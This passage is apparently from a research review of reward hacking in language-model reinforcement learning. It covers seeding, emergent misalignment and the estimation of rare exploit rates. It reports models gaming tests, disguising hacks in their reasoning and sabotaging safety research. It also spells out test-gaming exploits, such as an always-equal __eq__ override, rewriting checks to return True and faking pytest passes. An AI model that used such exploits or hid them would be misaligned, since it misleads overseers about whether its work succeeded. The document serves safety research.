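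Without seeding, EleutherAI's Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack, and Anthropic reportedly had similar trouble getting its Claude models to find exploits unaided. Seeding also lets researchers choose the exploit and vary how strongly they seed it, but it means they supply part of the behavior they set out to observe.

### Demonstrations that slipped through a filter

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues did this for their arithmetic puzzle, in which a model can cheat by editing the files. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a correct expression, for example by rewriting the check to return True. Those answers passed, so they stayed in the data and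 made up about 1.2% of it, or roughly 190 examples.

The team tested this fine-tuning on the models that had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, but they began to hack within 100 steps and their rates peaked at 80% to 90%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked.

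A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the change. When the team removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The model correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other version of the experiment.

The small dose is less surprising given how many exploits it could produce in each training step. If a fine-tuned model cheated in 1% of its rollouts, a step with 32 puzzles and eight rollouts each would contain about 2.6 exploits, and the verifier would accept every one that ran correctly. The examples may also have taught the model when to cheat. Since o4-mini cheated after failing to find a solution, a model that copied it would cheat mostly on puzzles it could not solve, where few honest attempts would earn reward.

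Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, using 5%, 10% or 20%. Larger shares led to earlier hacking in all three small models they tested. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, even 5%, which amounted to only 100 hacks. In the earlier experiment, the same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples that included about 190 hacks. The share of hacks therefore seems to have mattered more than their number, although the two experiments also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

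Seeding may reduce hacking in a model that already finds an exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of about 60% without fine-tuning. In the dose experiment, the 3B Qwen model levelled off at about 19% with the smallest dose and at roughly half with the larger ones. Most of its fine-tuning examples were honest solutions, which may have made such solutions more competitive with the exploit.

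Seeding can also change which exploit a model learns. The unseeded 3B model always cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, but it suggests that seeding is a poor way to determine which exploit a model would have found unaided.

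### From the puzzle to ordinary Python problems

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether three of the trained models would also hack on HumanEval and LeetCode problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They counted a program as a hack if a language model judged that it had copied values from the visible tests or just returned a constant. The hacking rate is the share of hacks among programs that passed the visible tests.

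| Model | Earlier rate on HumanEval | HumanEval after training on the puzzle | LeetCode after training on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 17% | 10% |

The earlier rate was measured before any fine-tuning for the two Qwen2.5 models but after fine-tuning for Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B's increase came during reinforcement learning.

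The seeded models had learned to override the check on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers instead. One of Qwen3-8B's programs, for example, hard-coded the answers to the two visible tests of a sum-of-squares problem. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than one particular technique.

That conclusion is plausible, but the new problems closely resembled the old ones. The prompts again presented a solution file and a test file, and said that only passing the tests would earn reward. On HumanEval, the judge agreed with human reviewers in 75% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, so the small gap between the two Qwen2.5 models means little. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had also learned to hack the puzzle without seeding, so its results are weak evidence of the examples' effect.

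Better evidence comes from changing the reward. Penalising hacks on the puzzle lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Since these runs started from the same seeded model, much of the transfer must have come from rewarding hacks during training.

### Describing the exploit instead of demonstrating it

Researchers can also tell a model that an exploit exists and leave it to write the code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from the company's own model training. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits. In others, the team first trained the model on synthetic documents that contained the same information and resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention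 the exploits.

The study used three exploits against pytest, a common tool for testing Python code. The first ends the test program early with a code that signals success. The second adds a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. The third returns an object that counts as equal to anything. On the sum-of-squares problem, it could look like this:

```
class AlwaysEqual:
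    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sum_squares(nums):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

When a test compares the result with 14, Python asks the object whether it equals 14, and the answer is always yes.

Anthropic's models learned to hack and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment: training on a narrow behaviour leads to broad misconduct. Outsiders could not check the result directly because neither the models' weights nor the training environments were public.

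Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at AISI with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Olmo 3, a family whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. For the document runs, they trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts, followed by 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then ran reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems with all three loopholes open.

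The documents increased the models' knowledge of the exploits much more than their use of them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding problems without hints, the trained models hacked extremely rarely, and the original models never did. This small base rate was enough for both Olmo models to learn to hack with each of two random seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to.

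With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most training settings, even though the prompt told them not to use the exploits. Detailed descriptions in plain English worked more consistently than code or subtle hints for the larger Olmo model. It also learned faster with a smaller penalty, or none, for drifting from the starting policy.

The failure with GPT-OSS is surprising because EleutherAI had found that, after fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20B was far more likely than Qwen to cheat without being asked. But EleutherAI's examples demonstrated exploits, while AISI's documents described them. AISI also had to train OpenAI's finished GPT-OSS models on the documents, whereas it could train Olmo on them before post-training.

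Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tried the same two methods on four other models, with 1,461 hard programming problems and 500 training steps. All four learned to hack from hints, and also from the 49,152 documents, even though these repeatedly described the exploits as misaligned behaviour.

The models also used different exploits after reading the same documents. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the test program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more often used the configuration file. Llama 3.1 8B had resisted Khalifa's demonstrations, so resistance to one kind of seeding in one environment does not make a model generally safe.

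The team also ran reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B without documents. These models rarely passed even the flawed tests. Honest solutions seldom worked because the problems were hard, and the models did not make up for this by finding the loopholes. The documents probably determined whether hacking appeared at all in this environment.

### Documents that discuss hacking without instructions

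Anthropic had earlier tested whether a model would hack more after training on documents that say models like it tend to hack. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about a fictional world, one in which Claude always hacks when it can and one in which it never does. Neither set demonstrates a hack. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged them to satisfy the wording of a request at the expense of its purpose.

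| Model | Hacking rate before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The effect was less consistent in other models. One did not hack more after the first set of documents, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. The tasks also allowed for failings, such as exaggerating a phone's features in a review, that are milder than most coding exploits.

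In a separate test, Haiku received simple Python exercises and the grading code, which had comments pointing out that a program could overwrite the test function. After training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and some light training on answer format, Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. It tried in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.01% after the opposite set, and never succeeded in either condition.

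The difference looks negligible in an evaluation but could matter in training. In a run of 51,200 rollouts, the size used by Wong, Engels and Nanda, a success rate of 0.03% would produce about 15 rewarded exploits even without any learning. The documents might therefore allow a run to reinforce an exploit that it would otherwise never reward.

More realistic post-training reduced the test-overwriting to zero or within the margin of error, but differences that are barely visible before reinforcement learning can still emerge during it. In another experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which the models showed little reasoning about reward. They then trained the models in an environment that accepted hacks. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents about Claude hacking reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often.

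### Prompts that forbid or permit hacking

Prime Intellect also varied the prompt in its experiments with the planted word "silver". One version added a restriction against writing about metals or metallic colours, and another gave the model permission to optimise for any scoring pattern. The table gives the step at which hacking began to rise sharply.

| Added message | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
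|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Restriction | 41 | 53 |
| Permission | 51 | not within 100 steps |

Both models started hacking earliest under the restriction. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models process "do not" less reliably than the topic. If so, the restriction raised the base rate. Researchers could check this by sampling a few thousand texts under each prompt before training, but Prime Intellect does not report those rates.

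Each condition had only one run, so chance may explain part of the pattern. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, an apparently equivalent run of the 1B model without an added message took 58 steps, so the gap between 51 and 64 steps is not convincing. The restriction's lead is larger. The result for permission on the 3B model has no obvious explanation, though the message gave no information about which word to use.

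Experiments with code exploits seem to give the opposite result. When Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on the 7B Olmo model, it learned to hack fastest when asked to hack and slowest when discouraged from it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues likewise found that prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it. Under these prohibitions, the written reasoning of both Qwen models hid or disguised nearly all of the hacks, so a researcher checking the reasoning would have missed most of them.

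But the prompts in those experiments described the exploits even when they prohibited them. The comparison therefore shows that forbidding a described exploit slows learning relative to permitting it, but not that forbidding it is safer than leaving it out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' results suggest that leaving it out is safer. Gemma and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned to hack from prompts that described and prohibited the exploits, while versions trained on prompts without the description rarely passed the tests. The two sets of runs started from differently fine-tuned versions of the models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

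Prohibiting an exploit reveals less to a model that already knows it. When Khalifa and colleagues told their seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to modify the tests, hacking stayed below 20%. But the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles under the milder of two wordings, and none under the stricter one.

Seeding an exploit by prompt can also make the hacking depend on the prompt. In another of Khalifa's runs, the prompt explained how to override the check, and the model did so almost every time. When the researchers removed the explanation after training, hacking nearly disappeared. This helps a developer who wants to keep a learned exploit out of the finished model, but a researcher who wants to study the hacking in other settings may have to keep the hint in the prompt or seed the exploit with documents instead.

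### Simpler exploits first

Another approach is to train a model on easy exploits until it begins to try harder ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments with increasingly sophisticated ways to game the reward, starting with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to Hu, Wright and colleagues, this training made models more likely to game the remaining tasks, and some even changed their own reward function.

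Training on exploits in order of difficulty works only if practice at one exploit raises the base rate of the next. Suppose a moderately difficult exploit has a base rate of 0.01%, a hard one has a base rate of 0.0001%, and mastering each exploit makes the next one 100 times as likely. Once the model has mastered an easy exploit, the moderate one appears in 1% of rollouts and training can reinforce it. Once the model has mastered the moderate one, the hard one appears in 0.01% of rollouts, so a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about five examples instead of 0.05. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the true factor could be close to one if the exploits had little in common.

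Later work has moved away from such carefully ordered sequences. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) examines whether reflecting on feedback during a task can lead a model to game it, without any change to the model's weights. The experiments by MacDiarmid and his successors describe the final exploit directly. This approach is simpler and gives more control, but it cannot show whether a model would progress to that exploit from milder gaming.

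Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. The evidence includes a progression from simple gaming to tampering with the reward that persisted despite standard countermeasures. But the base rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions.

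A sequence of exploits differs from the common practice of ordering tasks by difficulty. Deng and colleagues found that an easy-to-hard order made hacking start earlier, but it did not teach the model a simpler exploit first. They suggest that it left the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, until late in training, when the model had already found some hacks. Other orders substantially delayed hacking, so a developer can reduce this risk and still plan the order of tasks.

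### Whether researchers discover only what they planted

One objection to all these methods is that the model learns an exploit because the researchers taught it one. Some of the evidence supports this. The seeded model in the arithmetic puzzle used a cheat from its fine-tuning examples, and the models trained on documents used exploits that the documents described. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the unseeded policy hardly ever produced the planted patterns. None of these runs shows how often a model would find the exploit by itself.

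The objection is weaker when the seed resembles something that happens in practice. Khalifa's cheating examples came from a widely used model that nobody had asked to cheat, and a developer who filters training answers by test results could easily keep such examples. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking may also end up in ordinary pretraining data. But a synthetic set of tens of thousands of documents on one subject is far more concentrated than normal pretraining text. Hu, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they made the information artificially prominent by placing all their documents together at the end of pretraining.

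Models also learn to hack without deliberate seeding. Wong, Engels and Nanda's Qwen model learned to overwrite the tests without a description of the exploit, and two of Khalifa's eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

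In the broadest unseeded experiment, the researchers trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied software tasks with loopholes, without documents or hints about the exploits. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat first. On one set of tasks that the researchers had designed to resist simple tricks, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

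GPT-OSS 120B is also one of the models that failed to learn from AISI's documents, so whether a model needs seeding depends on the environment as well as the model. "Unseeded" is also a relative term, because OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS before the experiment, and the researchers chose hackable tasks and arranged them to encourage exploration. The experiment shows that hacking can arise without planted knowledge of the exploits, but not how often this would happen in a typical training run.

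### Misalignment after hacking

The method of seeding matters more for claims about what happens after a model learns to hack. The unseeded GPT-OSS and Kimi models learned to hack often, but their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Their hacking carried over to only some new environments. The researchers suspect that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward.

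AISI's results fall between this finding and Anthropic's. In the four runs where Olmo learned to hack from documents, average misalignment across the tests was 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of the increase came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. The documents had raised misalignment in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any reinforcement learning, so anyone who compared only the original and final models would wrongly attribute that increase to hacking.

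Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the effect of documents more directly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions could not earn as much reward as exploits. The prompt described the available hacks. Before this, they trained some of the models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. They hoped this framing would stop the hacking from leading to wider misconduct.

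The documents had the opposite effect. Nearly every model that had read them was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than the models that had only the prompt. In both groups, the models that hacked ended up doing so about 100% of the time, but those that had read the documents were more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

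Extra practice at hacking probably doesn't explain the gap. The model stops learning once every rollout in a group hacks successfully, so an earlier start adds little training. Jose and Stastny think the documents, despite presenting hacking favourably, may have strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

Seeding with documents cannot be the whole explanation for misalignment, because models that learned to hack with only the prompt also became more misaligned than models that never learned to hack. But a prompt is also a form of seeding, and the unseeded experiment used different models and tasks. A fair test would train the same model in the same environment with documents, with hints, and with neither, and compare only runs that reached the same hacking rate. The unseeded runs would need an exploit common enough for the model to find.

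### How exploits spread once they are present

Findings about how an exploit spreads are more reliable, because GRPO's update does not depend on where the exploit came from. If two policies are otherwise alike, GRPO reinforces an exploit with a probability of 1% equally whether the policy learned it from synthetic documents or from ordinary code. Exploit use also rises slowly at first and then rapidly in both seeded and unseeded runs.

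In practice, seeded and unseeded policies differ in more than the exploit's base rate. Khalifa's seeded 7B model hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely token and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. For the unseeded 3B model, the rates were nearly equal, at 60.7% and 60.0%. Khalifa and colleagues take this difference as a sign that seeding had concentrated the model's probability on one standard way of cheating. Hacking may therefore start at a different time and reach a different final rate in an unseeded run than in a seeded one, even if the exploit has the same base rate in both.

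We need unseeded runs to estimate how often hacking would arise unaided, and there are few of them. Two of Khalifa's eight models hacked, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 65%, even if we treat the eight as a random sample of models. That range also applies only to a puzzle in which the model could see and edit the code that checked its answer.

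## Estimating an exploit's chances before it appears

An exploit can be too rare to turn up in an affordable test and still common enough for training to find. If a developer draws n rollouts from the starting policy, all of them miss an exploit of base rate p with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n rollouts without an exploit, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

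base rate < 3/n

A thousand rollouts without an exploit rule out exploit rates above about 0.3%. With 256 rollouts per training step, an exploit at that rate would appear 0.77 times per step on average, more than three times as often as the test-overwriting exploit that took over in Wong, Engels and Nanda's runs.

Those runs drew 51,200 rollouts each. To be 95% confident that such a run would contain fewer than one exploit on average, a developer would first need to sample about 154,000 rollouts without finding an exploit, three times as many as the run itself. Limiting the chance of even one exploit to 5% would take about three million. Sampling takes less compute than training because it needs no weight updates, but few developers would sample that many rollouts for a preliminary check.

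Small samples can also hide large differences between models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

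Exploit rates also differ between prompts, and the highest rate in a large set of prompts is probably higher than the highest in a small one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this to extrapolate from a small evaluation set to the risk at deployment scale. The forecasts can be sensitive to which prompts the evaluation set contains.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researcher draws outputs from a second distribution q, the proposal, which produces the exploit more often than the policy π₀ does. Each exploit then gets a weight, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal:

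estimated rate = (1/n) Σ E(yᵢ) × π₀(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here E(yᵢ) is 1 if output i contains the exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy begins its reasoning with "the checker only looks at the file format" in one rollout in 10,000, and cheats in half of the rollouts that begin this way. Its base rate is then one in 20,000. Suppose also that a proposal begins with this sentence in 20% of its rollouts and continues exactly as the policy would. Each of those rollouts has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 100 rollouts from the proposal, about 20 begin with the sentence and ten of these cheat, so the estimate is

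10 × 0.0005 / 100 = 0.00005

which is the correct one in 20,000. Plain sampling would need 20,000 rollouts to find a single exploit on average.

The method fails when the proposal rarely samples a common route to the exploit. Suppose the policy also reaches the exploit by accident in one rollout in 1,000, without any reasoning about the checker, and the proposal takes this route only once in 100,000. The true rate is then 0.00105. A sample of 100 will almost certainly miss the second route, so the estimate stays near 0.00005, which is 21 times too low. In about one attempt in 1,000, the sample includes a rollout that takes this route. That rollout has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100, which raises the estimate to about 1. The estimate is unbiased because its average over many attempts is correct, but nearly every attempt gives a number that is far too low.

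The best possible proposal would write only exploits, in the same proportions as the policy writes them. Every weight would then equal the base rate, so one rollout would give the exact answer, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing the base rate.

Long outputs make the weights unstable, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios at each of its tokens. If the proposal's probability is 2% too low at each of 300 tokens, the program's weight is too high by a factor of more than 400.

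Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering the model. They took the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe answers and added it to the activations while the model was writing. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or let the steered model write only the beginning of an answer. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer.

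This form of steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect when the behaviour is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a score that also rewards near misses. When the weights become unstable, they keep the copy closer to the original. For the simplest events they tested, such as the presence of particular tokens, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at rates below one in ten million, even after accounting for training the copy. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for such rare events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

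Other methods need no proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically move the sampling budget to unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the event. For example, an exploit might take three actions, each with a 5% chance once the agent has taken the earlier ones. Plain sampling would need 8,000 rollouts on average to find the exploit once. A researcher could instead start 256 rollouts, keep the 13 or so that take the first action, copy those to make 256 again, continue to the second action, and do the same for the third. The product of the three measured success rates estimates the exploit's probability. This works even if the actions tend to occur together, because each rate is measured only on rollouts that have already taken the earlier actions.

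The difficulty is recognising which unfinished outputs are promising. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations as a guide. The ideal guide would be the probability that an unfinished output will end in the event, but Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of the output, this probability is what the researcher wants to estimate.

Methods also differ in the direction of their errors. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the inputs are random and the model always picks its most likely token. It notes that importance sampling will probably fail if examples of the event are hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirmed this on models with one to four layers, where importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the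 rarest events. A method that extrapolated from internal activations never returned zero but tended to overestimate. For a developer, an underestimate is usually worse, because it makes a dangerous training run look safe. A researcher who wants to see an exploit emerge loses more from an overestimate, since the run may end without one.

### Reasoning borrowed from a model that cheats

None of those studies estimated the rate of coding exploits. EleutherAI tried this in 2026 with djinn, its collection of coding problems with deliberately flawed verifiers. It wanted to find out whether importance sampling could reveal a growing tendency to hack before any hacks appeared.

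EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit, saved copies of the model at several points, and measured how often these copies used ten other types. The main analysis excludes two of the ten, hard-coding and resource exhaustion, because ordinary bad code can trigger both.

The team assumed that when exploits are very rare, a model is most likely to produce one by first reasoning about how to cheat. The team therefore needed reasoning that led to exploits but still resembled the studied model's own. It fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS, called the donor, on test problems followed immediately by exploits, with no reasoning. When allowed to reason, the donor still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually stated the intention to exploit the verifier. Because the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, the donor's reasoning style stayed close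 to the original model's.

EleutherAI calls this method reasoning interpolation. The team placed the first few words of the donor's reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning and let that model write the rest. Since only the opening came from the donor, the weight depends only on the opening:

estimated rate = average of E × P(opening | studied model) / P(opening | donor)

The team also tried openings from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B and others that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The table shows how likely the openings were under the earliest copy of the studied model, and how often they led to exploits. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely opening.

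| Source of the opening | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploit rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploit rate, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS donor | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Qwen donor | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

The GPT-OSS donor did best on both measures. Even so, at a log-probability of −15.8, the studied model would write that particular five-word opening only about once in seven million rollouts. Longer openings led to more exploits but were far less probable.

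To check the estimates, the team also measured exploit rates by plain sampling, with 64 attempts per problem for the first five copies and three attempts per problem for the last three copies.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
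| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI reports that the early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The measured rate at step 1 is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty cannot explain a factor of 100,000. The early estimates also depended on between one and ten successful exploits with very different weights. Between steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. The same instability produces estimated rates above 100%, because the formula allows a few large weights to add up to more than 1.

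The estimates were better for four types of exploit that the model did not use before step 25. In one of them, the program searches the functions that called it for the expected answer. At step 25, the estimate for these four types was 0.081% and the measured rate was 0.099%. The estimates for earlier steps cannot be judged, because finding no exploits in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems shows only that the rate was below about 0.08%, and all three estimates were under that limit.

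### Predicting which exploits will emerge

An estimate that is far too low can still be useful if it rises before the exploit becomes common. EleutherAI's team therefore tried to predict which types of exploit the model would eventually use in more than 10% of its attempts. The team fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three copies and used the slope as the prediction. A control model, which the team had fine-tuned on ordinary coding and mathematics data, provided cases in which hacking never became common.

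Six of the 16 cases passed the 10% threshold. The team scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case that passed the threshold above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC with two copies | AUC with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the GPT-OSS donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
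| Openings from Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of sample exploits without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten cases that stayed below the threshold came from the control model, which was trained on data unrelated to exploits. So 48 of the 60 possible pairs of one emerging and one non-emerging case compare the two models, and only 12 compare exploits within the model that learned to hack. A method that told the models apart but ranked exploits within each model at random would score 0.90 on average. The perfect score with three copies is better evidence, but a random ranking would also put the two non-emerging exploits last about once in 28 tries.

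EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning in this study because it allowed many more experiments, made the learning curve more predictable and avoided software problems. But this probably makes prediction easier than it would be in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on exploits pushes the model towards hacking at every step, whether or not the model has produced a hack itself. In reinforcement learning, an exploit's probability may barely change for dozens of steps, then climb quickly after the model happens to be rewarded for it a few times. The slope over the first few steps would be less useful for predicting that climb.

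### Early exploits that look accidental

EleutherAI's most informative result explains why the early estimates were so low. The team searched for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning that led to exploits under plain sampling.

| Training step | Exploits | Share without any such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
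| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

In most early exploits, the model reasoned normally and happened to end up writing exploitative code. The donor's openings contained a plan to cheat from the start, a route the model rarely took at that stage. The same problem occurs in the numerical example, where the proposal neglects the more common route and nearly every sample underestimates the rate.

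A word search is a crude test because a model can describe a flaw in the verifier without calling it an exploit. The problem descriptions also contained hints disguised as specifications, so the model may sometimes have followed a hint as if it were part of the task. Both would make early exploits look more accidental than they were, but the fall from 75% to 16.7% is still hard to explain unless the model's approach changed during training.

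If early exploits are usually accidental, a developer who relies on the model's written reasoning to catch them would miss most of them, and reward would already be strengthening the exploitative code before the model wrote about cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits by finished models with visible reasoning, but the share may be lower early in training. Comparing each program's results on the training tests with its results on stricter tests would catch both accidental and deliberate exploits.

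EleutherAI had also considered using the method to find a model's most probable hacks and train them away in advance. The method usually misses those hacks, so it is no use for this. One possible improvement is to train a model to write openings that are both natural and likely to lead to an exploit, although openings that state a plan to cheat would still miss cases where the model reaches an exploit by accident.

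Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, do something similar with whole prompts. According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, they use reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from another model. The reward is based on the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour occurs. EleutherAI adds that the method penalises unnatural text and compares the target model's probabilities with those of a steered proposal, which gives the agent useful feedback before it succeeds.

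A lower bound can show that a behaviour is common, but not that it is rare. The search also changes the prompt, whereas a training run uses a fixed set. A developer could therefore use the search to find out that a model will cheat on some realistic coding task, but not to estimate how often it will cheat on the training tasks.

### Simulating a training run

Even with an exact base rate, a developer could not predict when hacking will take over, because the timing also depends on how training responds to sampled exploits. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues learn that response from small training runs and use it to simulate larger ones.

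Deng and colleagues collected data from 325 GRPO runs with 33 different settings, which produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took around 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. In 305 of the runs, the policy could replace the run_tests() function, as in Wong's environment. In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and asked for the simplest possible code, and the verifier accepted any program that passed those examples. They counted such a program as a hack only if it also failed every hidden test.

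The simulator contains no language model. For each training problem, it stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities for the problems in the batch, and then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ(next step) = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

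Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of a behaviour, such as hacking, relative to "something else" on a particular problem. The learning rate sets η, and A and b depend on the sampled outcomes, weighted by roughly the advantages GRPO would give them. At the start, Δ is zero, so the A term is also zero and only b can change Δ. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another through b. Once Δ is nonzero, A can amplify or dampen the change.

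The simulator uses log-odds, which lets it reproduce the slow start and sudden rise of hacking in real runs. Suppose 0.1% of rollouts on a problem are hacks and 20% are correct solutions. If only the log-odds of hacking change, raising them by 3 increases the share of hacks to 2%. Raising them by another 3 increases it to 29%, and a third increase of 3 brings it to 89%.

To test the simulator, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model and predicted onset, the point at which half of the rollouts contain a hack, for the 4B model. They tested eight recipes, each a combination of problem order, rollouts per problem and learning rate. One recipe was the same as in the 0.6B runs, so only the model size differed. They simulated each recipe 100 times and trained the 4B model with it ten times.

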